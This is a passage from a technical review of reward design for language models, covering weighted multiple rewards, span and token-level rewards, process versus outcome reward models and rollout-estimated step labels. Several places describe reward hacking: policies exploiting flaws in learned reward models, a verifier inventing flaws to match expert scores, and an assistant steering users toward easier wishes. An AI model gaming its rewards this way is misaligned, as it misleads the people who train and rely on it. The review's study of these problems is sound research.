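Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and got a very high completeness score. Without the factuality model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Removing the completeness model harmed the answers least, and they still scored higher for completeness than the starting model's (0.07).

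Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two weights, and chose a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. No combination is right for every reader, since a student and an expert might want different balances, and this method requires a new training run for each balance.

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to avoid retraining. One is to write the desired weight for each aspect into the prompt, but language models respond poorly to small numerical differences. Another is to train a separate model for each aspect, then either average the models' parameters or run all the models and average their predictions for each token. Averaging predictions gives more direct control over the text but takes much more memory.

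### Combining scores in later systems

Adding several rewards into one score can also lose information, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many recent systems use. In GRPO, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

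Suppose two answers are each graded on two pass/fail tests. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, their totals are 0 and 1, which GRPO converts to −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO converts them to the same scores, so the policy gets no extra credit for the second pass. Liu and colleagues convert each reward separately and then add the results, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. However, separate conversion can exaggerate trivial differences. With only two answers, completeness scores of 0.50 and 0.51 would also become −0.71 and +0.71.

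Changing the reward weights doesn't always change which reward the policy mainly optimizes. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and in under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to keep them short first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference.

Giving the reward for length only when the answer was correct worked better. With the rewards converted separately, this rule raised accuracy on a 2024 competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same rule could be used to withhold a reward for good style from any paragraph with a factual error. But these experiments used automatic checks of whole outputs, so they don't show how well the rule works when people mark parts of an output.

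Rewards also compete when training image generators. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training only on general human preferences made images less faithful to the prompt, and training only on faithfulness made them less appealing. Using both rewards, each converted separately, improved faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a prompt-dependent gate and a veto to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards.

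A reward model can also learn from several kinds of label and still output a single score. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a model for judging grammar corrections. The model learns to predict which of two corrections is better, how they compare on separate criteria, and whether each marked error is gone. The developers then remove the part that makes the last prediction, so the finished model doesn't need marked errors. The marked spans help the model learn what matters in a correction, but they don't determine which parts of the text get a reward.

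### Rewriting the disliked spans

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its own responses using the annotator's marks and reasons, and did not train a reward model. They prompted it to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and it output the whole text after each fix. It could change words outside the span if the repair required it, but a program rejected versions that changed too much. This produced 277 chains of versions with 1,303 steps.

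For the three-sentence Moon answer, the first rewrite would change 35 days to 29.5, and the second would replace the clause about Armstrong with an explanation of eclipses. Each pair of adjacent versions then becomes a preference pair, with the later version preferred.

The model can learn from such pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. Its loss for a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$ is

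$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a new kind of score, which measures how much more likely the text has become since training began.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When two versions differ only in one number, "35" in one and "29.5" in the other, the terms before the number are identical and cancel when the versions are compared, and most of the terms after it nearly cancel. Training therefore concentrates on the edit, although nobody assigned a reward to it. Two independently written responses share too little text for this to happen.

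Near-identical pairs have a disadvantage in DPO because the loss depends only on the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the better version falls by 2 and that of the worse one falls by 5, the loss improves even though the policy has become less likely to write either. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that this happens especially when two responses differ in only a few tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO training on their stepwise pairs could break down completely. They tried four loss functions for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data. They ended up using DPO for ranked responses and a variant called APO-down for all the rewrites.

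### How well the rewrites worked

Four annotators compared responses from the resulting models on 40 new prompts, making 263 comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues converted these into Elo ratings. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for each model's difference from the best one.

| Training pairs | Elo from people | Difference from the best model | Elo from an automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
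| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Two responses ranked by a person | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final version | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, reduced to match the other methods | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | | 1629 |

The 169-point gap (1634 versus 1465) means that people would prefer the model trained on adjacent versions about 73% of the time. The interval is wide, corresponding to a range of 51% to 81%. The gap was larger and more certain with the automatic judge, which made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

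Rewriting one span at a time may not have been necessary. Pairing the original with the final version, or using fewer adjacent pairs, did about as well. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the intermediate versions may in some cases be worse than the original, because a half-revised text can be inconsistent.

The comparison with ranked responses isn't quite fair either. The models trained on rewrites started from a version of Llama that had already learned to imitate the final rewrites, while the model trained on ranked responses started from the original. This probably didn't matter much, since imitation alone gave an Elo of 1377, slightly below the original model's. The loss functions also differed, and the effect of that is harder to assess.

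A more serious gap is that no model was trained on rewrites made without human marks. Llama might have improved its responses just as much if the prompt had only asked it to find and fix weaknesses. Marking and rewriting together beat ranking, but the experiment can't show that the marked spans alone caused the gain. CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tried using a language model to mark the spans.

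### Rewards for single tokens

People can also edit a text. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, asked annotators to improve the less preferred response in a pair with as few changes as possible. The edits show which tokens made the response better or worse. A reward model learned to score the new words above the ones they replaced, and gave every token its own reward during PPO training. The method improved the win rate against a reference model by up to 5.1% compared with ordinary PPO.

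Most token-level methods start from a preference or score for the whole response and estimate how to divide that signal among its parts, without human judgements of the parts. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score short phrases using only preferences between whole responses. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides each sentence's reward among its tokens so that the shares add up to the original amount. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) measures how much each token influenced a reward model's score, because collecting enough human labels for tokens would cost too much.

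Other methods change DPO, which weights every token equally. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) has a language model judge which response is better, and gives more weight to the tokens that received the most attention during that judgment. Weights can also come from the policy's own changes in probability, but these can assign a lot of importance to punctuation and line breaks. According to *Se-DPO* (2026), the tokens that appear important also change considerably during training, so fixed weights become outdated.

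These methods can direct training towards the words that best explain people's choices, but they add no information about where the faults are. A single preference for the Moon answer, however it is divided, could not reveal that the answer's figure of 35 days was wrong. The evidence for the methods is also fairly narrow. *GAW-PO* notes that researchers tested most of them either in a single domain or on dialogue, safety and summarization with language models as judges.

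### Training on span labels for translation and code

Translation is well suited to span rewards because years of MQM annotation have produced many marked errors. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severity. They gave each token in a span a reward based on the error's severity, and gave correct text a separate reward. Models trained this way did better in both automatic and human evaluation than models trained with a single score for each sentence.

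The standard MQM weights did not work well as rewards without adjustment. One difference is that MQM counts a major error once, however long it is. When every token in the span gets the penalty, a ten-token error receives ten times the total penalty of a one-token error.

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a similar method for training Google's open TranslateGemma models. A model trained on human MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023 marked errors in new translations, and the standard MQM weights turned its marks into token rewards. Another model marked phrases that a native speaker wouldn't use. The training algorithm added the results to whole-translation scores, which applied equally to every token.

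Professional translators then compared the largest model (27 billion parameters) to the Gemma 3 model it was based on. TranslateGemma scored clearly better on MQM in seven of ten language pairs and about the same in the two pairs into German. It scored worse from Japanese to English (13.4 against 11.6, where lower is better), mainly because it mistranslated names. The team didn't train a version without the span rewards and had also trained the model on a lot of new translation data, so it is unclear how much the span rewards contributed.

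In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) obtained labels from conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant, without hiring annotators. An engineer who writes "no, revert it", for example, is rejecting what the assistant has just done. A language model labelled the engineers' reactions as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Each label applied to the assistant's entire response to one request, a far longer span than a marked phrase.

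The simplest use of such labels is to imitate the conversations but learn less from the responses that users rejected. The weight given to those responses needs care, because a rejected response can still contain many sensible actions. Imitating everything equally scored 41.8% on average across three software repair benchmarks. Giving rejected responses a weight of 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving them out gave 37.2%.

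The Qwen Team's preferred method, Span-KTO, trains the model to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and to imitate neutral ones. It doesn't need paired responses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, it solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. On an internal benchmark, it solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. The team didn't apply the same kind of training to labels for whole conversations, so the results show that learning from users' rejections helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on knowing which response a user rejected.

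## What do step labels add to checking the final answer?

A program can check the final answer to most mathematics problems at almost no cost, so paying people to label each step is worthwhile only if it leads to more correct answers or to sounder reasoning behind them. Most of the early evidence comes from two studies, one of primary-school problems and one of competition problems.

### How people label the steps

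Uesato and colleagues showed raters a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if the solution could no longer be correct without undoing that step. For the training data, the researchers labeled every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistaken step and all later ones "incorrect". To get the most from a small budget, they used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. They collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

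Lightman and colleagues had each solution labelled up to its first mistake, using the positive, negative and neutral labels described earlier. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When choosing solutions to label, they favoured those with a wrong final answer and a high score from their current reward model, since the model must have mis-scored at least one step in each.

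The two procedures treat the steps after a mistake differently. In the earlier fraction problem, a model wrote $5x = 6x - 7$ instead of $5x = 6x - 14$, and then concluded that $x = 7$, which follows from the wrong equation. Uesato and colleagues would label this last step incorrect, because their labels describe the whole solution so far, while Lightman and colleagues would leave it out of training. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so their benchmark requires identifying only the earliest error.

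### Turning step labels into one score

A PRM can be a language model that reads a solution and predicts each step's label as one extra token at the end of the step. Training raises the probability of the label the person gave, just as ordinary language-model training raises the probability of the next word. The trained PRM can score every step in a single pass through the solution.

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores:

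$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the PRM's probability that step $t$ is correct, and $T$ is the number of steps. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct. Neutral labels can count as either positive or negative. Suppose a PRM gives these probabilities for two solutions to the fraction problem:

| Solution | First step | Second step | Third step | Product | Lowest score |
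|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $5x = 2(3x-7)$: 0.98 | $5x = 6x-14$: 0.95 | $x = 14$: 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Flawed | $5x = 2(3x-7)$: 0.98 | $5x = 6x-7$: 0.20 | $x = 7$: 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

When step scores are multiplied together, one bad step is enough to give a flawed solution a low score. But the product also penalizes length. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, even though each step of the longer solution scores higher. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest step score instead, which avoids this particular problem.

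An outcome reward model can have almost the same design as a process reward model. The one that Uesato and colleagues trained also made a prediction after every step, but the label was always whether the final answer was correct.

### Similar answers on primary-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared several methods for training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The most outcome-based method gave the model five worked examples, let it attempt the problems, and trained it on attempts that reached the right answer. The process-based methods first trained it to imitate thousands of worked solutions written by people, and some added a PRM. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers selected one either by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model.

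| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
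| Worked solutions, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues found that outcome and process supervision led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the rate of flawed reasoning differed more. They emphasize that this rate was at best 12.4% with training directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still got the right answer, 12.

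Step labels explain little of that gap. With the same policy, replacing the outcome reward model with a PRM lowered flawed reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in the 200 that raters checked. The worked solutions mattered more. A model that imitated them before training on final answers had 3.7% flawed reasoning, compared with the 12.4% for a model that started from five examples. But the model that imitated worked solutions still had 12.1% when there was no reward model to choose its solutions.

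The outcome reward model did well partly because it had learned to recognize bad steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it had trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, where wrong steps may lead to the right answer more often than they do in word problems.

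The system could also use scores from either kind of reward model to decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of questions where the PRM was least confident, its error rate on the questions it attempted fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Choosing among many solutions to harder problems

Lightman and colleagues found a larger benefit on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked the solution it scored highest. They also ran the test on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per problem.

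| Method of choosing | MATH, 500 problems | Recent exams, 234 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The PRM's lead on MATH grew with the number of solutions to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores highly.

These scores are now out of date. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 83.9% of the same 500 problems in a single attempt. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision is still useful, but it has two confounds.

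The outcome reward model was trained on over ten times as many solutions as the process reward model (PRM). Its solutions were drawn at random, while the PRM's were selected for being convincing but wrong. The outcome model's labels also came from checking final answers, so it learned to score solutions highly even when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Its lower score compared with the PRM could reflect the training set, the misleading labels or the missing information about where errors were.

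Lightman and colleagues separated these explanations in a smaller experiment. New human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label solutions instead. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the PRM's label for each step, its single label for the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best, whether the models were trained on one solution per problem or 200. The PRM's whole-solution labels came second and final-answer checks third.

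The same judge produced the step labels and the overall verdicts, so the difference between their results shows the value of locating the error. The difference between the overall verdicts and the final-answer checks shows the harm done by accepting solutions that reach the right answer by luck. However, a model's labels are probably more consistent than people's and easier for another model to learn, so the experiment is good evidence that locating errors helps, but weaker evidence of how much human labels would help.

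It is less clear why this study found a larger benefit than the one on primary-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels, and any of these could have contributed to the difference.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Lightman and colleagues judged their reward models by final answers, which become a worse guide to reasoning as problems get harder. For PROCESSBENCH, Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers for errors. The experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

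Besides wrong calculations, experts could object to a missing condition or justification, and harder problems offer more opportunities to leave one out. The solutions came from twelve older open Qwen and Llama models, so the percentages don't describe current models.

Better models still have this problem. By 2025, models trained on final answers could answer nearly every question in some major competitions. But Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that such models still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted incorrect proofs with obvious gaps.

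### Why reasoning models relied on final answers

DeepSeek-R1 showed how much a model could improve with outcome rewards alone. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, using a program that rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why its developers abandoned PRMs after trying them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the PRM to correct them takes more computing power and complicates training.

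This is consistent with the results on MATH, because Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among solutions from a fixed model and never trained that model on the PRM's scores. DeepSeek's developers also found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score. It can learn to exploit any learned reward model, including one that judges only outcomes. For general requests, DeepSeek-R1 used learned reward models of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

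First-error labels also suit reasoning models poorly because these models can correct their earlier mistakes. R1-Zero, for example, learned to stop, write "wait" and reconsider an earlier step. If a solution makes a mistake in its third step and corrects it in its tenth, a PRM that follows the first-error rule counts every step after the third as wrong, including the correction.

Lee and colleagues compared reward models on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, a process reward model (PRM) beat a comparable outcome model. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference partly to self-correction and partly to length, since errors in judging steps accumulate. If a PRM marks each correct step as correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, it marks every step as correct in 90% of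 correct five-step solutions but only 36% of correct 50-step solutions.

The most reliable reward model in the test wrote its own check of the solution before giving a single verdict. It was trained only on outcome labels but could still examine individual steps. However, a language model produced the step labels for the 14 subjects, and many were wrong, so the result is weak evidence about expert labels. The test also counted lucky guesses as successes.

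Outcome rewards remain the basis for training reasoning models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checking of answers and code as a strong foundation that many open-ended tasks and complex agent interactions lack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards are easier to exploit if they are badly specified.

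### Grading proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a grader has to judge its reasoning directly. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's flaws and then scores the whole proof. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error. Mathematical experts scored the first training proofs on the same scale.

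At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to the expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by also giving 0.5 and inventing a flaw to justify it. The researchers had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's grade, so that inventing flaws reduced the reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as graded by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

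The model that writes the proofs is also trained to assess them. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment make up the other 24%. A proof that scores zero still receives a reward of 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly identifies what is wrong with it, but receives nothing if the self-assessment describes it as complete. The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

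In this method, the verifier looks for particular errors but the proof receives one overall score, so nobody has to divide the proof into steps or label them. Human experts graded proofs and criticisms for the earlier training rounds. In the last two rounds, the verifier examined each new proof several times, the second model checked the verifier's criticisms, and their combined verdict replaced the experts' labels.

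### Grading an agent's actions

According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), most agent training also relies on outcome rewards, which make it harder for agents to learn to correct intermediate errors. One of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs does not apply to agents, because each tool call is a natural step. Some properties of a tool call, such as its format, are also easy to check. The training method in *Agent World Model* (2026) ends a run with a reward of −1 as soon as a tool call has the wrong format, and otherwise bases the reward on the result of the task.

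Judging whether an action was useful is harder than checking its format. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes a method that rewards a tool call for matching a reference solution or making progress towards it. This reward could undervalue a good approach that the reference doesn't include.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses process scores only for failed runs. A language model checks how many of the listed requirements each failed run met, so a run that met four out of five scores higher than one that met only one. Successful runs have already met every requirement, so adding a process score would reward them twice for the same achievement.

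Process rewards can also keep an agent from settling too early on one way of working. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained only on outcomes stopped improving after about 200 updates, as its choices became less varied. With process rewards added, its choices stayed more varied, its reward kept rising, and it scored higher on two benchmarks.

Uesato and colleagues give another reason to judge individual actions, though their mathematics experiments couldn't test it because a bad step in mathematics usually spoils the answer. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might earn more reward by steering them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no extra reward when users' wishes later change as a result.

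Human step labels are still used to train PRMs, though often alongside cheaper data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a random 20% of PRM800K and adds three solutions labelled only by outcome for each step-labelled one. Other developers replace the human labels with rollout estimates, using final answers to infer whether each step was good.

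## Can step labels be estimated automatically?

A rollout estimate labels a step without anyone reading it. A language model completes the solution from that step several times, and a program counts how many completions reach the known final answer. If the model can still get the problem right from there, the step counts as good.

### How rollout labels work

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled about 440,000 solutions to primary-school and competition problems in this way, with eight continuations from each step. If $N$ continuations end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step can get either of two labels:

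$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The answer to the earlier fraction problem is 14. Suppose the model writes eight continuations from the correct line $5x = 6x - 14$, and seven of them reach 14. The line gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.875. From the mistaken line $5x = 6x - 7$, seven continuations end with $x = 7$, but in the eighth the model multiplies out again and gets 14. The soft label is only 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, so the mistaken line counts as correct.

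Despite such errors, the labels were useful. A 67-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and a PRM trained on hard labels chose a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for an outcome reward model. The PRM also did better than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Math-Shepherd attributes this to its dataset being four times as large and to PRM800K containing GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models tested.

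The method replaces human work with a lot of computation. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the total computation at 38.8 times that of training an outcome reward model.

### A chance of success is not a verdict on the step

The success rate depends on the model that finishes the solution as well as on the step. A correct opening line for a very hard problem can get a low score because the model rarely solves the rest, and a wrong line can get a high score because the model later corrects it. Rollout labels therefore train a value model, which predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes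 this from a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct.

If the model succeeds from a step with probability $p$, all $N$ continuations fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Suppose it succeeds 30% of the time from a correct step, and 10% of the time from a wrong one. Hard labels then go wrong this often:

| Continuations | Correct step marked wrong | Wrong step marked correct |
|---|---|---|
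| 4 | 24% | 34% |
| 8 | 6% | 57% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 81% |

With more continuations, a correct step is less likely to be marked wrong, but a wrong step is more likely to be marked correct because the model has more chances to recover from it. This fits the results in Math-Shepherd, which checked its automatic labels against manual labels for 160 steps from primary-school problems. With four continuations, 86% of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell with more continuations.

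Requiring two successes out of eight would cut the share of wrong steps marked correct from 57% to 19%, but would raise the share of correct steps marked wrong from 6% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that higher ones produced worse PRMs, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success.

Soft labels need no threshold, but eight attempts give only a rough estimate. A correct step with a true success rate of 30% gets a soft label of 0.125 or less about a quarter of the time, and 0.5 or more about a fifth of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the label as a count, such as three successes in eight attempts, to avoid treating the ratio as exact. Even a perfect estimate would give the step in this example a label of only 0.3, although the step is correct.

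Rollout labels are less accurate on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven models to finish the solutions. The two sets of labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, and a 32-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 1.5 billion.

Using a stronger model may not help, because it makes a different kind of mistake. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with the expert labels in PROCESSBENCH. The rollout labels tended to place the first error too early on problems that a model usually failed, and too late on problems that a capable Qwen model usually solved, because the Qwen model had corrected the real error.

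Collecting more of the same labels doesn't remove this noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 3.17 million steps from solutions to problems with images, all labelled using rollouts. Many steps labelled correct had led to the right answer in only a few of 16 continuations, and these affected training like errors mislabelled as correct. They selected 10% of the solutions, favouring those that mixed correct and incorrect steps and whose correct steps had high success rates. A PRM trained on this subset did as well as one trained on the full set.

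### Human, model-made and rollout labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from people, a language model judge, and rollouts. They tested how well each PRM located the first error in PROCESSBENCH solutions and how well it chose among eight answers. F1, the score for locating errors, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions where the PRM finds the first error and the share of correct solutions where it finds none, so a PRM that approves everything scores 0.

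| Labels | Training samples | Locating errors, average F1 | F1 on GSM8K (primary school) | F1 on Omni-MATH (hardest) | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Rollout | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

Human labels gave the best F1 with less than a third of the data. Rollout labels did best on primary-school problems but poorly on the hardest ones, where the PRM found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions.

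The human labels covered different solutions from the other two sets, which may explain part of the human labels' lead. They also follow a first-error rule like the one used for PROCESSBENCH. The language model and rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the comparison between them is cleaner.

The order reversed when the PRMs chose among eight answers, though the differences were small and all three did worse than majority voting, which got 66.2%. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that this task is scored only on the final answer, and rollout labels are built to predict whether that answer will be correct. A PRM that checks the reasoning marks down solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step, and it loses points when it then picks a solution with a different answer.

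Zhang and colleagues tested this on PROCESSBENCH solutions with a correct answer and a flawed step. A PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2% of them on average, compared with 3.8% for the same base model trained on the Math-Shepherd data. Several published PRMs were largely scoring outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found that these PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

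Rollout scores also need to be combined differently from scores based on human labels. If a model's chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9 over three steps, the product of the scores is 0.135, even though the solution now has a 90% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues got better choices by using only the last score. Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, had already found that the product and the minimum work well with human labels but poorly with rollout labels.

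### Cleaning up the labels

The Qwen team's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the language model's labels place the first error at the same step. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these samples located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hardest cases.

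The team then applied the filter to a larger set of 3 million samples and kept about 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 and chose a correct answer 67.6% of the time, which also beat majority voting.

Ding and colleagues cleaned rollout labels without a stronger judge. To account for a problem's difficulty, they divided the model's success rate from a given step by its success rate from scratch. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time from a certain step, the adjusted label for that step is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. They used adjusted labels for the steps just before the estimated error, where the error's location is least certain, and hard labels elsewhere. They ran continuations only for solutions with wrong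 answers, and took their correct examples from problems that the model usually solved.

To handle self-correction, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation counted as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with human labels, but only to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a PRM, replaced labels that differed strongly from its predictions, and trained again. This second stage works only if the PRM's predictions are right more often than the labels they replace.

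Another approach is to represent recovery in the PRM itself. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* has the PRM predict two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

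If the reasoning is 90% likely to be valid and the next line has a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of repairing anything, $p_t$ falls to 0.18. A later correction with a repair probability of 0.7 and no chance of breaking anything raises it to about 0.75. Under the first-error rule, $p_t$ would have stayed low. The final $p_t$ can be trained on whether the answer was correct, so the model can also learn from solutions without step labels.

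### Process rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues get step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions. Their outcome reward is the score that DPO uses, which compares the trained model $\pi$ with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is a sum over tokens, so it divides into steps:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{step } t \mid \text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{step } t \mid \text{earlier text})}$$

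A line's reward is $0.69\beta$ if training doubles its probability and $-0.69\beta$ if training halves it. This is called an implicit process reward because nobody labels the steps.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards is a kind of average of the final reward $r$ over the reference model's possible continuations:

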